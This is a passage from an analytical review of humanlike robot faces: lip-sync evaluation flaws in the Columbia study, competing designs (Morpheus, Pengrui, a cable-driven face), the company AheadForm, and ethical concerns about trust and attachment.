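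Those error bars show the standard deviation across the frames of one sentence, so they describe how much the error varies from moment to moment, not how uncertain the average for the whole language is. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains that measuring ten people's heights gives ten pieces of information about a population, but measuring one person ten times gives only one. Hundreds of frames from one Korean sentence are likewise a single sample of Korean.

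The error bars are also wide enough that a real difference between languages could fall within them. In the first English passage, the average error was 0.0140 and the standard deviation was 0.0091. If the female recording in the language test varied as much, another language could have an error 65 percent higher and still fall within its range.

Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly greater variability for Russian and Chinese to the complexity of their sounds. But the test used only one sentence per language, so the cause could equally be the choice of words or the voice.

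The target is a problem here too, because Wav2Lip learned from British television. If it gives a Chinese sentence English-looking lip movements, a robot that copies them will still score well. In the Chinese syllable "tu", for example, the lips already round for the "u" while the speaker is making the "t" (Li, Huang and Li, 2026, *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*). A native speaker might notice if the robot's lips didn't do this, but the Columbia study did not ask native speakers.

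The test shows that the robot can follow videos generated from speech in 11 languages without new training, so the team would not have to collect new robot data for each language. But nobody measured how convincing the robot was, so Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* (2026) goes too far in reporting that it could "convincingly utter" ten languages.

### The song

Hu and colleagues filmed the robot moving its lips to one English song as a demonstration. They report no score or ratings for the performance.

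The Creative Machines Lab introduces the robot's singing with the words "A robot Composes a song and sings it" and describes an album of a dozen songs "composed and performed by the AI". In the documented demonstration, the music generator Suno produced the song and the robot supplied the lip movements.

Singing is worth testing separately because singers hold vowels longer and express more emotion. Fu and colleagues tested one sung clip. The retrained Columbia method had an error of 0.0195 on it, between its errors on the two spoken clips, which is a little evidence that singing is not noticeably harder to copy than speech.

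Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test on their own robot in *SingingBot*. They used 40 short vocal clips in several languages and asked 40 people to rate the robot's singing. It scored 3.57 out of 5 for lip synchronisation, 3.05 for emotional resonance and 3.02 for realism. They also estimated the range of emotion in its face, which the latent distance for a mouth would largely miss.

### The trouble with B and W

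Hu and colleagues write that the robot "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape" for words such as "grandma" and "blue". In Columbia Engineering's announcement, published the same day, Lipson says, "We had particular difficulties with hard sounds like ‘B’". He says sounds that pucker the lips, such as "W", were also difficult.

Both statements can be true. The paper's evidence, a set of photographs and a video of individual words, shows that the robot can close its lips for a "b", but not how often it succeeds in ordinary speech. The first test passage alone requires about 13 lip closures, so the team could have counted how many the robot completed. Without that count, Lipson's remark is the better guide to how reliably the robot handles these sounds.

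A "b" is difficult for motors because it is so short. Li and colleagues, who work with a 14-motion robot mouth, explain that the opening consonant of a Chinese syllable usually takes up less than a fifth of the syllable. If the software follows that timing strictly, the motors cannot fully close the lips before they have to open again, so Li and colleagues hold the consonant's mouth shape slightly longer than the sound requires. The Columbia method has no such rule, although its closure penalty favours firmly closed lips.

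The word tests provide even less evidence about "w". The team chose words to cover closed lips, long vowels and several other features, but of the 26 words they list, only "between" contains the sound.

In the paper, Hu and colleagues call the system's performance "far from perfect". Besides a better training loss and the component trained on aligned data, they propose more degrees of freedom, more training data and a longer stretch of speech as context. The last seems the most promising for "b", because the FAT currently receives only one future frame. Lipson expects the sounds to improve "with time and practice", but practice won't help if the motors are too slow.

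### Trust, comfort and eeriness

None of the 2026 tests measured trust, comfort or eeriness. The raters watched short videos and chose the best lip movements, and nobody in the study talked with the robot. According to the description of the public dataset by Hu and colleagues, the evaluation assessed "perceptual quality and motion realism", but raters were not asked in either version of the question whether the robot looked realistic.

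The tests cannot show whether better lip movements made the robots less eerie, though they may well have that effect. The paper nevertheless concludes that the robots are "one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley", and Hu told Columbia Engineering that "we are close to crossing" it.

Researchers have measured eeriness in other robots. In *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* (2023), Diel, Sato and colleagues showed 64 people videos of human faces, computer-generated faces and an android called Nikola. In some videos, parts of the upper face moved at least a quarter of a second late. People rated each video from 0 to 100 for how uncanny, strange and humanlike it looked. The delays made Nikola's happy and angry expressions more uncanny. The Columbia team could have used the same scales for its three versions of the robot.

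The rest of the face may matter as much as the lips. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026), 100 people rated a conversational robot under several conditions, including one in which only its mouth followed the speech. They gave the highest ratings to the version with full facial expressions, coordinated neck movements and reactions while listening. So a robot with excellent lip movements could still look wrong if its eyes and cheeks stay still while it talks.

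## Other face designs and the move towards products, 2024 to 2026

EMO's builders used rigid parts to move its silicone skin and had the robot learn how its face behaves by making random movements. Three other research groups faced the same problems with silicone but chose a different mechanism, a different approach to learning, or both.

### A face designed with its simulator

Li, Li and Liu (2024), in *Driving Animatronic Robot Facial Expression From Speech*, began with how the skin should look and worked back to the motors. They used linear blend skinning, a method from computer animation. In their version, a digital face is a neutral shape plus a weighted sum of fixed changes, or blendshapes, such as a closed eye or a smile:

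T(θ) = T₀ + Σ θᵢEᵢ

T₀ contains the positions of 4,792 points on the neutral face, Eᵢ is how far and in what direction blendshape i moves each point, and θᵢ is that blendshape's weight, from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.5 for the smile moves every point halfway to the full smile. The team used 51 blendshapes from Apple's standard set.

They built a simulator in the animation program Blender and used it to choose where the mechanism should hold the skin. They settled on 21 control points and designed the hardware to match. Of the robot's 31 servos, 24 move the eyes, eyebrows, nose, cheeks and mouth, four move the jaw and three move the neck.

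Each of the 24 servos moves a steel cable 1.5 millimetres thick inside a Teflon tube with the same inner diameter. Unlike Eva's wires, the cable can be pushed as well as pulled, probably because the tube leaves it no room to buckle. The far end of the cable turns a small rocker arm behind the skin. The cables let the motors sit away from the crowded front of the face, an advantage over EMO's rigid parts.

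When the robot speaks, a neural network turns the audio into 51 weights, 25 times a second. The formula gives the shape the skin should take, and the simulator calculates the servo angles that should produce it. The network was trained on three-dimensional recordings of people speaking, so the robot did not have to babble. The recordings covered 12 people, and the team set aside those of two people for testing. But the simulator calculates positions rather than forces, and the method has no step for learning how the silicone pulls back.

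Li and colleagues measured the result with reflective markers on the real face. Over ten speech sequences, the typical error was 3.86 millimetres at the mouth, 5.03 at the jaw and 1.74 at the nose. When they tested the blendshapes separately, closing the mouth, which is important for speech, gave the largest error of any mouth movement.

The network produces weights at over 4,000 frames a second on a graphics card, the speed given in the abstract, but the robot itself runs at 25 commands a second. Its servos take 0.12 seconds to turn 60 degrees, so they can turn 20 degrees between commands. The team wanted every control point to cross its full range in that time, which is possible only if the full range needs no more than 20 degrees of turning. The software also filters out movements faster than seven cycles a second, which reduces jitter but may soften a brief lip closure.

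Twelve people compared the generated motion with motion recorded from real speakers. They preferred the recorded motion in 45 percent of tests and the generated motion in 29 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. That is a respectable result for the network, but the videos showed a plain digital face, so the test provides little evidence about the robot.

### Morpheus

Morpheus, which uses linkages for the eyebrows, eyes and mouth and strings for the nose and cheeks, has a more elaborate mouth than the 2026 Columbia head. Its mechanism holds the lips at eight points, and its jaw can slide sideways. Two motors move a tongue, which the Columbia head lacks. But Zhang and colleagues found that gluing the skin on made the face harder to debug and adjust. They suggest magnets or clasps for a future version, so EMO has the better design for maintenance.

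Morpheus learned from 5,000 random faces, five times as many as its builders say the EMO team collected in 2024. Its network predicts 468 facial landmarks from 26 motor commands. To make an expression, the software compares the predicted landmarks, cᵢ, with those of a digital target face, c*ᵢ:

error = (1/N) Σ |cᵢ − c*ᵢ|

It then changes the commands step by step to reduce the error, whereas EMO's inverse model returns its commands in one pass. An inverse model may average two good sets of commands into a bad one, which the search avoids by settling on one workable set. The search should take longer, though. Zhang and colleagues call their robot's expressions real-time in the introduction, but later acknowledge "relatively high inference times" and leave near-real-time dialogue to future work. They give no timings.

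The robot can say the same sentence with happiness, anger, fear or disgust because the team trained a speech network to separate the words from the emotion. During training, the network takes the words from one recording and the emotion from another, and learns to produce the facial movements for that combination. The Columbia lip-sync method has no comparable control over emotion.

For the main test, the team filmed Morpheus speaking 100 sentences with each of the four emotions and ran existing expression-recognition software on the 400 videos. The software identified the intended emotion in 80 percent of them, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was highest for anger and happiness, at 91 and 90 percent, while a quarter of the disgust videos were misclassified as fear.

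Without the strings, recognition fell to 64.5 percent. This shows that moving the nose and cheeks helps Morpheus, but it is weaker evidence against rigid faces in general, because the team removed four motors from a face designed to have them. The designer of a fully rigid face could have found another way to move the cheeks. The team also concludes that eyebrows matter more than the mouth, but moving only the eyebrows scored 44.75 percent and moving only the mouth scored 43, a difference of seven videos out of 400.

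The group's next design went back to linkages and has no separate module for the nose or cheeks. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, the team argues that current faces, including EMO, each suit only one face shape, and that the mechanism must be redesigned by hand for any other. Their software reconstructs the head in 3D from a single portrait, then calculates link lengths that allow large movements within anatomical limits. It checks the assembled parts for collisions and moves any that overlap by the smallest distance that separates them. If that distance is too large, it reduces the parts' range of movement and tries again. The method aims to avoid much of the manual correction that EMO's magnetic skin makes quicker.

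### Pengrui

Pengrui resembles EMO more closely, because rigid linkages move all of its skin. The main difference is its 32 stepper motors, which turn in small, fixed increments. Of these, 23 control facial expressions and nine move the eyes and neck. The linkages end at anchors moulded into the silicone. This should keep the anchors from shifting, but every replacement skin needs its own set of anchors in the right places.

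Chen and colleagues, who built the robot, credit this hardware with "significantly faster dynamic responses" and a larger range of motion than traditional designs, but they publish no figures for either. They also list 48 degrees of freedom. Its 32 motors can control at most 32 movements independently, so the 48 probably include joints that move together.

None of the three groups reports how loud its robot is, though the noise of Eva's servos could distract listeners and a comparison with stepper motors would be easy.

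Pengrui's software finds its commands in one pass, as EMO's does, but the team trained it with an additional penalty:

loss = ‖a − ã‖² + ‖e − ê‖²

Here a is the recorded command, ã is the predicted command, e is the expression the robot made, and ê is the expression that a second network predicts from ã. A wrong command that hardly changes the face is therefore penalized less than one that makes the expression wrong.

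This is sensible, but the team did not test the same network without the second penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty helps. The full system's commands were off by 17 percent of a motor's range on average, compared with 26 percent for copying the commands of the most similar recorded face.

The team also warns that ageing silicone and worn motors may gradually change the robot's expressions. EMO presumably has the same problem, although its skin is easy to replace.

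### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Face | What moves the skin | How the software finds commands | What the main test compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' face (2024) | steel cables that push and pull | a simulator works back from the desired skin shape | markers on the real skin with the simulated face |
| Morpheus (2025) | linkages, with strings for nose and cheeks | step-by-step search through a learned self-model | the intended emotion with the one software recognised |
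| Pengrui (2026) | linkages | learned network, one pass | predicted motor commands with recorded ones |
| Columbia head (2026) | linkages with magnetic connectors | learned network, one pass | images of the robot with a generated video |

Results given as a distance in millimetres, a recognition rate, a command error or a distance between compressed images cannot be compared directly. Even results in the same unit may not be comparable. Morpheus has a lower lip error than the 2024 face, about 2.4 millimetres against 3.86, but its figure compares two digital faces before any motor has moved, while the 2024 figure was measured on real silicone.

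Ranking the four robots would require giving them all the same recordings, tracking the same points on their skin and showing the results to the same viewers. Fu and colleagues retrained the Columbia method on their own robot, but they were comparing software on one face, so their test does not show which mechanism is best.

### What other groups took from Columbia

Hu and colleagues put the data for the 2026 paper on Dryad and the code and trained model on Zenodo, both public archives. Their availability statement does not mention mechanical drawings. Another laboratory can therefore retrain the software, as Fu and colleagues did, but would have to design its own mouth.

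Smaller ideas have spread too. The Morpheus team followed EMO in training the upper and lower halves of the face separately, which makes each learning problem smaller. The Pengrui team took its baselines from Eva 2.0, which used an untrained network, a barely trained one and the most similar recorded face. Sharing baselines makes results easier to compare across papers, but these were fairly easy to beat in 2021 and still are.

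### AheadForm

The 2026 paper gives Hu's present address as AheadForm, Inc., in New York, a company he founded that sells lifelike robot heads. The paper lists no competing interests, but his commercial role is relevant to his claim that robots are close to crossing the uncanny valley.

AheadForm was founded in 2024 and announced its seventh funding round, worth several hundred million yuan, in July 2026, according to *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮* (Zhou 周, 2026). The investors include Shunwei, the investment firm of Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun, and the robot maker AgiBot. Zhou traces the company's technology to EMO but does not say which Columbia mechanisms or programs its products contain.

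The article also calls the head in one of AheadForm's viral videos "Emo". This is probably a mix-up, since a copy of the company's home page, *We're Building A Head For AI*, lists four series named Origin, Elf, Mecha and Mimetic.

AheadForm has shown several working robots. *Chinese humanoid robots reach sci-fi levels of realism* (Chen, 2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented the Elf V1, a fantasy character with realistic skin and eye movements. In late 2025 AheadForm turned a character from the online game *Nishuihan* into a robot with 30 movable points in its face. Its skin is heated to 36.5°C, which should avoid the cold touch that Mori found eerie in a prosthetic hand.

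In July 2026 the company exhibited the Origin F1 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In an interview there, Yicai's *对话首形科技U航* (2026), Hu described the company's Character Mind software, which connects a language model to the robot and gives it a memory and a consistent personality. He compared the robot's social ability to a ten-year-old's, though this was a founder's impression and not a test result.

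The published specifications are hard to compare. ARY News' *Chinese robotics company unveils human-like robot face* quotes AheadForm as saying the Origin M1 has "up to 25 micro motors". A Xinhua item in Tuttoggi.info's *Cina, robot umanoide ultra-realistico stupisce alla WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the robot in Shanghai has more than 200 control points. The two robots may be different models, and a control point does not necessarily have its own motor.

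The reported price of $150,000 is also best treated as unconfirmed. It appears in the headline of a blog post on Oddity Central, *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable* (Spooky, 2026), but Zhou had written five days earlier that AheadForm had not adequately disclosed its prices, customers, orders or deliveries.

AheadForm's larger ambitions were still plans in July 2026. It intended to spend part of the new money on a standardised production line. Zhou also thinks it could sell heads to companies that make robot bodies, and CGTN said the robots might "one day" provide companionship. So far the company has mostly made heads and upper bodies, which are enough for a character that greets museum visitors.

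Zhou doubts that custom characters will scale, because each one needs its own facial frame, skin, hair, voice and personality. A screen can also talk to visitors, and it has no skin to wear out. These are good objections. The Morpheus group's automatic design method addresses only the first, and only for the mechanism.

UBTech, a competitor, has moved faster towards putting robots in homes. The Star's *UBTech’s lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship arriving in homes across China* (2026) reports on its silicone-skinned U1. According to Zhou, news of 13,000 orders lifted UBTech's shares, which then lost almost 24 percent in six trading days. The orders suggest some demand for lifelike robots, but the share price could have fallen for many reasons.

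### Trust as a benefit and a danger

AheadForm argues on its home page that a humanlike head makes a robot more approachable, and that this matters especially in work that depends on trust, such as teaching and healthcare. In the 2026 paper, Hu and his co-authors warn that people could exploit a robot's emotional appeal "to gain trust from unsuspecting users", especially children and older people. They add that even well-meant robots could create emotional bonds that harm normal relationships, and ask designers to guard against manipulation and excessive trust. In Columbia's announcement, reprinted in ISPR's *Columbia U. engineers build a robot that learns to lip sync* (2026), Lipson says that "we have to go slowly and carefully".

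The people most at risk are also the intended users. The paper proposes robots for education and for slowing cognitive decline in elder care. The two publications it cites in support are both about education, so the claim about cognitive decline needs its own evidence.

Those who see benefits regard trust as part of what makes a robot useful. Zhang and colleagues describe a museum guide that answers children's questions well but fails to hold their attention because its face doesn't move. They call an expressive face "indispensable" in healthcare and education. Engagement is a reasonable hope, but "indispensable" goes too far because software judged their robot's expressions and no pupils or patients took part. The Pengrui team cites research on robotic pets for older people with dementia, but those pets don't have humanlike lips, so the research can't show what a realistic face would add.

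Hu replied in the Yicai interview that he had never meant robots to replace human relationships. He described them as new companions that make up for something when people feel emotionally empty. He also welcomed regulation, partly because exaggerated claims about AI frighten people. His argument is stronger for someone who has nobody to talk to than for a child who might otherwise be with friends, since a robot meant to supplement friendships can still replace them.

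An experiment could directly test the worry that realistic faces make people trust robots too much. Two versions of a robot would give the same advice, some of it wrong, but one would move its lips accurately and the other would move only its jaw. If people followed the wrong advice more often from the robot with accurate lip movements, those movements would be increasing trust even though the advice was no better.

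Attachment may depend more on an AI's memory than on its face. Hu told Yicai that attachment depends heavily on memory, and that people might form lasting bonds with an AI whose memory was continuous and unlimited. He thinks current technology falls short of that, but Character Mind already includes memory. If he is right, safeguards for these robots would have to cover what the software remembers about a person as well as how convincingly the face moves.
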